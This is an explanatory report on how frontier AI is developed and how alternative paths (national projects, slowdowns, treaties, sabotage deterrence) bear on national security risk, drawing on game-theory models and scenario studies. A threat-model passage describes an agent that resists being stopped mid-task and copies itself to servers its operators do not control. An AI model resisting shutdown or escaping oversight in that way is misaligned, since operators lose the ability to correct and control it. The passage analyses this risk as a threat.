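# Alternative development paths for AI and whether they would reduce national security risk

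## How AI is built today and how it threatens national security

A few private companies in the United States and China build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They compete to make systems that can do as many kinds of work as possible, as soon as possible. Researchers, politicians and some people inside the companies have proposed alternatives, including a single government project, a project shared between states, a slower pace and an international treaty. Each of these is a development path, meaning a combination of who builds AI, how fast, how openly and what kind of system. Supporters of these alternatives often argue that they would lower national security risk, which is the chance of serious harm to a state's safety, independence or political order. Such harm could come from rivals, terrorists, insiders or AI systems themselves.

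### The present path

The competition centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *Converging Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, names three ingredients of such a model: algorithms, data and compute (computing capacity from specialised chips). During training, a developer uses these chips to process text, code, images and other examples, gradually adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model.

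The largest current AI models are trained with more than ten billion times as much computation as the largest models of 2010, according to Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI. The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The cost of computing on this scale helps explain why so few companies compete at the frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

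AI models increasingly work as agents, which take many steps towards a goal, using software tools and reacting to the results. AI also does a growing share of AI research. If this goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. Much of the argument about national security depends on how far that process will go.

The United States leads China in AI, by a margin that depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased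 America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of coding tests. But a week later, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, found it well behind in a simulated attack on a company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

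By December the gap between American and Chinese models looked wider. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American models pulled ahead again?"), by the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), reports a ranking in which Anthropic's best model scores 65 and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and comes twelfth. 祁 suspects that recursive self-improvement in American laboratories is part of the reason. He also points to American efforts against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities. But part of the apparent widening comes from a change in the tests. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world until late October, when the company behind the ranking changed its tests to give more weight to real software engineering and hard scientific work. 祁 thinks the new tests are fairer.

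American laboratories mostly keep their models' weights secret, while Chinese developers publish many open-weight models, which anyone may download. Gul points out that the United States has three companies at the very front, while China has dozens close behind. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, although China has only three of the world's sixty largest AI data centres (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). A rule that covers three American firms therefore has no simple Chinese equivalent. Secrecy also protects the leading companies' advantage only for a limited time. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average.

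Panellists convened by FAS (2026) cautioned against calling this a simple or symmetric race. The word "race" is hard to avoid, though, because many of the people involved act as if they are in one.

### The threats

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, told a US Senate subcommittee that artificial general intelligence (AGI) poses five hard problems for national security. AGI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at human level. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), draws on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. The five problems, together with theft of AI models and seizure of power at home, make a good checklist for any development path.

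The first problem is a decisive new weapon, one that gives an overwhelming advantage to whoever has it first. AI might produce one by speeding up research into detecting submarines. Nuclear powers hide missiles on submarines because an enemy cannot destroy submarines it cannot find. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that a decade brought a century's worth of progress. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines made its first deployment, the science would be fifty years past the point the submarine's designers expected at the end of its service life. The factor of ten is an assumption chosen for illustration, but AI could undermine nuclear deterrence in this way without anyone building an "AI weapon" as such.

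Shifts in national power happen more slowly and don't have to come from a single invention. Mitre argues that military history suggests adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. Pruet and colleagues give the marine chronometer as an old example. Its makers designed it for merchant shipping, but it let navigators determine longitude precisely, and countries that had been safe from European navies soon no longer were. Compute may become a comparable source of strength. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, put more weight on whether armed forces can absorb the technology at all, comparing AI to a feast that you can't eat if "your jaw is wired shut."

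AI could also widen access to weapons of mass destruction, which Mitre calls the "malicious mentor" problem. Someone with no laboratory training might ask a model to explain each step of growing a dangerous virus, and then to work out why the first attempt failed. Mitre concedes that building such a weapon is still much harder than knowing how to build it. FAS adds that a high score on virology questions does not prove that a model can help anyone do harmful work in practice. The gap between knowing how to build a weapon and building it may narrow as AI agents learn to carry out some of the tasks themselves.

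Another threat is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop. Suppose an agent has a long programming task, and its operators decide to stop it halfway. If it pursues the task single-mindedly enough, it will treat being switched off as an obstacle, and an agent with strong hacking skills might move itself to servers that its operators do not control. The people most worried about this threat argue that the system need not be malicious, because almost any ambitious goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Their case rests partly on theory, but the agent incidents of 2026, discussed in the section on slowing the frontier, provide some evidence for it.

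The last of Mitre's five problems is instability between states. For example, a government might bomb its rival's data centres because it believes the rival is weeks away from a decisive lead. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* already raises the possibility that adversaries will see such sites as a way to inflict harm. The government's belief may also be wrong. Mitre notes that beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology, so a war over AGI could start even if AGI were still far off.

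Theft can cancel any advantage that a careful developer has. In the simplest case, an employee copies the weights of a frontier model for a foreign intelligence service. A thief running the stolen weights on private servers could also leave out the safeguards that the developer built into the system around the model. UK AISI and CAISI had such safeguards switched off when they tested closed American models, in order to measure the most the models could do. Distillation is a slower way to copy a model and needs only its outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on cyber exploits, but this is still conjecture.

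The remaining threat comes from inside the state. A ruler who wants to suppress opposition has always needed police, informers and officials, and can fail if enough of them refuse. A ruler with AI that reads every message and flags every critic needs far fewer of these people. National security experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues worried about pervasive surveillance, mass manipulation and the concentration of decisions in few hands, chiefly under authoritarian governments. A democracy that won a contest for AI would face a similar danger, because whoever controlled the winning system would hold unusual power over fellow citizens as well as foreigners.

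Progress against one of these threats could worsen another, as Mitre stressed in a talk summarized in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For instance, locking all frontier research inside one guarded facility would make theft harder but a seizure of power easier. A proposal that seems excellent against one threat therefore has to be assessed against the others too.

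### Four choices that define a path

Most proposals change only one or two of the four choices. In the table, "as now" marks a choice that a proposal does not have to change.

| Path | Who builds | How fast | How openly | What kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present path | A few private companies | As fast as possible | Mostly closed in the US, often open-weight in China | General-purpose agents |
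| One government-led project | One state | Usually fast | Secret | As now |
| Project shared between states | Several states together | Members decide | Shared among members | As now |
| Slower frontier | As now | Below maximum speed | As now | As now |
| US–China agreement | As now, under common limits | Slowed or halted | Open to checks by the other side | Limits on the most capable |
| Open release | As now, then anyone can adapt | As now | Weights public | As now |
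| Training across many sites | Many contributors | As now | Varies | As now |
| Defences first | As now, with government help | Risky abilities wait for defences | Defenders get access first | As now, plus defensive tools |
| Narrow or non-agentic systems | As now | Varies | Varies | Specialised, or unable to act alone |

The rows can overlap. For example, a government project could build only narrow systems, and two states could agree to slow down while their companies kept publishing older models.

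### Why people disagree from the start

Two people can accept the same list of threats and still rank the development paths in opposite order, because they expect different things from AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups.

Some people mainly fear losing the race to build advanced AI. Their argument starts from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does most AI research and the leader's better AI produces still better AI sooner, so even a small lead keeps growing. They argue that the leader would then use that AI for military research and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other actors. Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine and point out that it assumes the winner can control the AI it has built.

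Adherents of the extinction doctrine reject that assumption. They expect AI to advance at roughly the same speed and reach the same power, but they think superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. They therefore think it hardly matters which country builds it first.

A third group expects AI to replace a great deal of human work without overturning the military order or ending civilisation. FAS describes a related view, that AI is a "normal technology". Its supporters often compare AI to electricity, which changed a great deal, but only over decades, as people rebuilt factories around it. They also point to the gap between what models achieve on tests and what they do reliably at work. FAS also describes a more sceptical camp, which regards much of the excitement as a bubble and worries about wasted money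 and systems that do not work.

The record so far does not establish whether a lead in AI feeds on itself. China's lag has stayed between four and fourteen months since 2023, which suggests that it does not. Those who believe a lead will bring dominance can reply that they expect it to accelerate only when AI does most of the research, and that the wider gap of late 2026 may be the beginning of this. That is possible, but the evidence is weak because the tests used to measure the gap changed.

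These beliefs largely determine which development path someone considers safer. People who fear losing the race see slowing down unilaterally as reckless, since a rival could use the time to overtake. People who fear losing control of AI see that extra time as the most valuable thing a government could gain. Those who expect AI to be an ordinary technology see less benefit in either racing or slowing down, because institutions already take years to absorb existing systems, and they would rather put the effort into training, testing and resilience. They are also more open to publishing model weights, because wide access helps more organisations use AI, though they take seriously the risk that it also helps less skilled attackers. The first group objects that publishing weights gives away the lead, and the second that a published system cannot be recalled.

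Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which Amadori and colleagues cite as a leading statement of the dominance view, proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win the race. For those who fear loss of control, that is too late, because the race will already have produced the system they wanted to prevent.

FAS thinks several camps could support better testing, more openness about what models can do, and officials who understand the technology. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful agency alongside AI systems and rival powers stay stable enough for anyone to arrange that. They consider these two conditions interdependent, which counts against any path that secures a national lead by giving up control of the technology, and against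 any path that promises control but ignores how rivals will react.

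## How rival states respond when one changes course

An alternative development path lowers national security risk only if rivals don't cancel the gain, so the case for it depends partly on how they would respond. If the United States halved the speed of its frontier research to make its models safer and China did the same, both countries would gain time. If China instead carried on and overtook the United States, Americans would face much the same dangers from models their own government couldn't control.

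No government can test a path on a small scale to see how others react, so researchers use game theory, written scenarios and exercises in which experts act out a crisis. A game-theoretic model specifies the players, the choices open to each, and each player's payoff from every combination of choices. Researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice, even if the outcome is bad for all of them.

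### From mutual sabotage to shared restraint

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, starts with a bad equilibrium of this kind. It models the United States and China as two players on the way to AGI. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but if they play the game only once, each sabotages the other, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below are invented to show how it works, with the American payoff first in each cell.

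| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and only 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging back and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is the better choice either way, and the same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 1, when they could have cooperated and got 3. Promising beforehand to cooperate does not help, because each side still gains by breaking the promise.

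Root then makes the game more realistic, which at first makes the outlook worse. A breakthrough in AGI might bring a "wonder weapon", in which case the loser faces military defeat as well as slower growth. In the invented table, the 4 might become 10 and the 0 might become −10, while the reward for cooperating stayed at 3. Each country would then gain more by cheating and lose more if the other cheated.

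Root also finds that playing the game repeatedly strengthens the incentives to compete. This is surprising because repetition is the usual textbook remedy for a prisoner's dilemma, since a player who expects to meet the same rival again can punish cheating later. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), which presents a separate RAND model, shows why the remedy may fail here. In its repeated game, each round carries some chance that one country reaches AGI, which ends the game. If a round lasts a year and the yearly chance of AGI is 2 percent, a country that cheats can expect about fifty years in which its rival might punish it, compared with about two years if the chance is 50 percent.

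Cooperation can survive in this model if AGI looks distant and both countries earn more from ordinary AI by holding back together than by racing together. The second condition is hard to meet when companies make money by having the best AI system. The first condition means that an agreement is easiest to keep long before AGI, when governments have the least reason to think they need one.

The possibility of a pre-emptive strike adds more instability. A country that expects to lose the race may prefer to attack its rival's data centres early, and the rival, expecting this, has a reason to attack first. During the Cold War, the prospect of nuclear retaliation gave both sides a reason to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI without this deterrent, because the winner dominates the loser so completely that the loser cannot retaliate. In this model,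 the expected damage from an AI disaster does not restrain either country, because a country that waits cannot prevent the disaster when its rival will go ahead anyway.

All of this assumes that second place is worth almost nothing, which is doubtful for a country with nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not let anyone reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a single strike. The attacker could never test the plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, unpredictable procedures and computers cut off from outside networks. Even a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not then safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

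Root's last model adds dangers that the two countries share, including misuse, the spread of AGI to others, and AI that does not do what its developers intended. As these risks accumulate, cooperating against proliferation can become rational for both countries.

Abraham and colleagues calculate how large the shared danger has to be. Each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one. Accelerating takes resources away from reducing risk. The first country to reach AGI receives a payoff *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country gets there first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*.

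When the other side keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) and bears the shared loss *c*. Suppose first place is worth 100 (*A*), second place is worth 20 (*B*) and the slower country has a 30 percent chance of winning (*x*). Accelerating then raises a country's chance of first place by 20 percentage points, and first place is worth 80 more than second, so the gain is 16. If *c* is 10, a country comes out ahead by accelerating, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 30, the loss exceeds the gain, and neither country has a reason to break away from a slow pace that both have adopted.

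However, a race remains an equilibrium even when the cost is 30. If China accelerates regardless, both countries bear the whole cost, and holding back only lowers the United States' chance of winning. The outcome now depends on what each expects of the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma for this kind of reason. This dilemma explains why treaty proposals put so much weight on verification, or checking that each party complies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

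In this model, the two governments also have to agree about the danger. If Washington puts the shared cost at 30 and Beijing puts it at 10, Beijing accelerates, and Washington's best response is to accelerate too. However, the model may be too pessimistic in assuming that one reckless project is as dangerous as two. If two are worse, a country that holds back reduces the danger even when its rival doesn't, which makes slowing down alone easier to justify.

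The value of winning an AI race is uncertain. A RAND simulation of competing blocs tracks how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have built up. The gap between the blocs grows until it is irreversible under some assumptions, but they converge under others. If they converge, winning the race brings little advantage.

### How competition wears away safety

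A country or company can become less careful gradually, dropping one test and then another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models this.

In one model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0, where the teams don't care who wins, to 1, where each regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

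The maximum capability, *μ*, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *μ* is 2, the gap between the most and least skilled teams possible matters twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

Consider first a race in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount. This raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting another team win. But the team already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and if it does win, its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

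*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* at 2 and the greatest enmity, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas for three levels of knowledge.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
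|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger because teams can use it to decide when to take risks. A team that discovers it is weak can make up the difference only by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it drops more of its precautions the closer the runner-up is in capability. It takes just enough risk that the runner-up would not gain by trying to beat it.

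Adding teams usually makes matters worse too. An exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field then makes it more likely that the winner is a highly skilled team with no need to take risks. Armstrong and his co-authors still recommend encouraging teams to merge, and they suggest building trust and sharing discoveries to reduce enmity.

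The finding about knowledge is a problem for proposals to have rivals inspect each other's laboratories. Inspectors who reassure a government that its rival is keeping a promise may also reveal that the rival is only a few months behind. But Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to achieve. Inspectors could avoid some of the problem by checking whether a laboratory takes its precautions without measuring how capable its models are, though the two are hard to separate in practice.

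These results depend heavily on the assumption that the first team to build AI wins for good, and that no other team can catch up, copy the winner or steal its work. If the benefits of a breakthrough spread quickly, losing matters less, which has the same effect as low enmity. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, whereas some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. Finally, the teams cannot bargain with or punish one another over their choice of safety levels.

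The underlying mechanism is easier to believe than the percentages. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in his chapter of the RAND and Pennsylvania collection that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security. He warns that as models become more capable, cutting corners could cause catastrophic security failures as well as faulty products.

### Deterring AI projects with sabotage

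In Root's first game, mutual sabotage is the outcome that leaves both countries worse off. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could instead restrain rivals. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

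The deterrence argument begins with a state that seems close to superintelligence while its rivals are not. The rivals expect that the leader will either dominate them or lose control of its system and endanger everyone. Either prospect gives them a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on its data centres and, if those failed, bomb them. A state that expects this has little to gain from trying to get far ahead alone, so it holds back. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes how Washington might threaten cyberattacks to keep China from a monopoly on superintelligence, and how Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might do the same to the United States.

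Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival finishes its AI project. This avoids the problem that the losing state might be unable to retaliate once AGI exists, but it makes deterrence depend on acting at the right time.

Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) doubt that governments would know when to strike a rival's AI project. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing, and a new algorithm might bring a sudden advance with no new construction. A government could strike too late, or attack a harmless project by mistake. Supporters answer that a serious attempt at superintelligence would need enormous computing facilities and many staff, which would give spies and hackers many ways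 in. They also propose gathering more intelligence on rival projects, and they don't think deterrence requires complete knowledge. Their argument seems reasonable for projects on today's scale, but less so if training becomes much cheaper.

The lack of a clear red line is another difficulty. A laboratory can hand a little more of its research to AI each month, and no single month gives a rival an obvious reason to attack, as a missile launch would. The paper proposes concentrating on recursive self-improvement, particularly attempts to have AI systems carry out AI research largely without people. It adds that a vague threat can still deter, because a government that does not know where the limit lies may keep well away from it. But AI already does a growing share of research at the leading companies, so the two sides could disagree in good faith about whether someone has crossed a line defined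 as "largely without people".

Sabotage could also lead to war. The state under attack might see a strike on its data centres as the start of a wider campaign, especially if its armed forces used the same computers. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game about superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends that states agree in advance on the steps between spying and open attack, so that neither mistakes a limited act for a larger one. It also recommends building the biggest data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures would help, but they require rivals to discuss calmly how they would sabotage each other.

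In his contribution to the collection with Kreps and Brundage, Karl Mueller of RAND describes three options for a state that fears an attack. It can protect its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals through transparency or shared technology. Threatening to retaliate works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish.

Better security creates a different problem for MAIM, which works only while AI projects are easy to damage. A state that buries its data centres and cuts them off from outside networks makes its rivals' threats less credible. It may only want to keep out thieves, but rivals could think it is preparing to race to superintelligence and attack before the work is finished. International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe and respond in kind.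 MAIM therefore conflicts with protecting model weights from theft, one of the few measures that most sides of the debate support.

For reasons like these, other RAND researchers prefer less aggressive strategies than MAIM. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the threat behind MAIM is credible and proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that it could survive the transition at any pace without trying to win the race or slow it. This strategy requires less of rivals than MAIM does, but it does little to reduce the danger of losing control of AI.

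### The case for going faster

If wars over AI are likely to begin with a misjudgement, a longer race gives states more chances to make one. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI, when states don't know what their rivals have or how they intend to use it. In her view, a race that was both faster and more transparent would shorten that period and give governments similar expectations about what was coming. She describes AGI as "cognitive infrastructure" that might later help governments predict events and misunderstand each other less.

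A RAND exercise, run six times, offers some support for her concern about ambiguity. In the scenario, as Rich Girven of RAND describes it, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, while an American company says it has already done so and asks Washington for help. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a great advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though this meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

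But the exercise also suggests why speed may not bring the clarity Kreps hopes for. The American company in the scenario announces that AGI has arrived, and the participants still disagree about what this means. Faster development could give governments more such announcements to interpret and less time to check each one.

Brundage rejects Kreps's argument more directly. He thinks the speed of the competition is itself the source of danger, because it encourages developers to neglect safety and leaves little time for careful regulation. In 2025 he forecast that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work, a capability that would also make cyberattacks and biological attacks easier to carry out. He fears that a state might feel compelled to attack first if it thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

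Kreps and Brundage partly address different threats. Kreps is chiefly concerned with instability between states, while Brundage also considers accidents and misuse, which developers have less time to prevent in a fast race. Even if instability between states were the only concern, Kreps's argument would require transparency as well as speed. Companies and armed forces in a close race have strong reasons to hide what they can do, so a policy that speeds up development may destroy the openness meant to make it safe.

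### Scenarios for a world with AGI

Game theory is good at isolating one incentive but poor at showing how politics, technology and business might affect each other. Scenario writers try to show these interactions through plausible stories. The RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) presents eight scenarios, which differ in whether one actor leads the development of AGI or several compete closely, and in which countries, if any, gain power as a result.

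| Outcome | Several actors compete closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both the US and its adversaries lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the scenario with a coalition of democracies, companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it faster and restrict their adversaries' access to advanced chips. AI helps defenders about as much as attackers, so no country gains a sudden military advantage.

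"Cold War 2" also has several developers, but the attempt to deny technology to China fails. The United States and China develop roughly equal AGI, and the United States no longer has a clear economic and military edge. Both deploy autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines around Taiwan and the South China Sea, where a malfunction or misunderstanding could start a war.

The two stories begin with a similar race, but the favourable one depends on three assumptions, and the outcome changes if any of them fails. American allies must cooperate on chip controls, because the United States does not control the whole supply chain. Technical leadership must bring a real advantage, though Pavel and colleagues concede that a fast follower might get most of the benefits. Developers must also be able to control AGI.

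Pavel and colleagues call the degree of centralisation crucial to the result. Their table gives this limited support, since all four outcomes appear under both centralised and decentralised development. Centralisation does change how each outcome comes about. A single leader might lose its power to a coup by AGI, whereas in a crowded field power might pass to companies, groups and individuals. But a government cannot predict from the number of developers alone whether it will benefit. The researchers also acknowledge that geopolitical decisions can in turn affect how centralised development becomes.

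Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its warnings about superintelligence, set out four scenarios for government strategy in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). In the light-touch scenario, governments leave AI mostly to private companies, much as they do now. In the second, the United States runs a national project to reach superintelligence before anyone else. In the third, states threaten sabotage to hold back each other's projects, as in MAIM. In the last, "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development and then use them.

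Barnett and Scher compare the four paths on the risks of losing control, misuse, war and lasting authoritarian rule, and they favour the halt. Their ranking depends on the belief that developers will not learn to control superintelligence in time. Someone who accepts their descriptions of all four paths but thinks control is manageable could prefer the national project, or leaving development to the companies.

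Neither set of scenarios gives the probability of any future. The share of scenarios in which AGI empowers the United States, two of eight, is not an estimate of how likely that is. Pavel and colleagues chose futures with large effects over likely ones, and they assumed that AGI is possible and transformative. They tested and revised their drafts through 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts, so the scenarios may reflect those experts' blind spots.

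Scenarios are more useful for identifying the assumptions a policy depends on. RAND's planners list the assumptions behind a plan, then choose signposts, which are events that would show an assumption is failing. For a policy that relies on keeping a lead, one signpost is how long Chinese developers take to match an American model. Another is whether Chinese chips become good enough to make export controls less effective. A government can watch both without deciding which scenario is most likely.

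Forecasts of the wider political effects are weaker. In August 2026, the think tank Center for a New American Security noted in *Superpowers and AGI* that the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China had received comparatively little rigorous study. Such study is difficult partly because uncertainty about the technology interacts with uncertainty about how societies will respond, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). The same paper argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Abraham's model of two identical countries doesn't include a territorial dispute like the one over Taiwan, and its payoffs don't change because of an election, a blockade or an accident at sea.

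## One government-led project

The game theory in the previous section treats the United States as a single player, although several competing companies build its AI. One proposal would bring the country closer to that assumption by having the federal government merge the leading laboratories' frontier work into one project and direct it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of such a project in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected Washington to start one by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence safely. He expected the companies to join more or less voluntarily, rather than be nationalised outright, and a few hundred leading researchers to move to a guarded site. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended that Congress fund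 a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. *America's Superintelligence Project*, an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, warned that Chinese spies could penetrate America's top AI data centres and that saboteurs could disable them cheaply, so a national project could not simply move into existing buildings.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which built something nobody was yet selling, a national AI project would take over the core of a large commercial industry. The wartime project also leaked key information to the Soviet Union, which makes the analogy less reassuring about secrecy than it may seem.

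### What Washington is doing instead

President Trump has ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Asked whether the government might buy shares in them, as it did with the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that he had raised the idea in June. OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5 percent of the company in July, while Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake. A 5 percent stake would bring in money and perhaps some influence, but it would not let officials direct research. Trump also told TIME (2026) that regulation can put companies out of business and that the United States is "winning against the world by a lot", views that make a government takeover seem unlikely.

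Oversight has still grown. An executive order in June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The review was voluntary and gave officials no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented the accord as proof that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The companies have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, with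 January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argues that the administration now effectively requires approval before release. If that is right, the government has an informal veto that its June order did not give it. Three bills before Congress would create a legal power to block dangerous models, and one would also place government evaluators inside the companies.

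Some people want to go much further, though not always for Aschenbrenner's reasons. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs. His concern is who controls the technology, and a project designed to address that might look quite different from one designed to beat China. On the other side, R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes these demands as part of a long history of calls for political control that follow every technological revolution.

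### How a government could take control

Ownership is the strongest form of government control over AI companies. Short of that, a government can test models with the companies' permission, require a licence to release them, station its own evaluators in laboratories, buy shares with voting rights, or become the main customer and set the terms. Each step gives it more say over what the companies build, while they keep their staff and shareholders.

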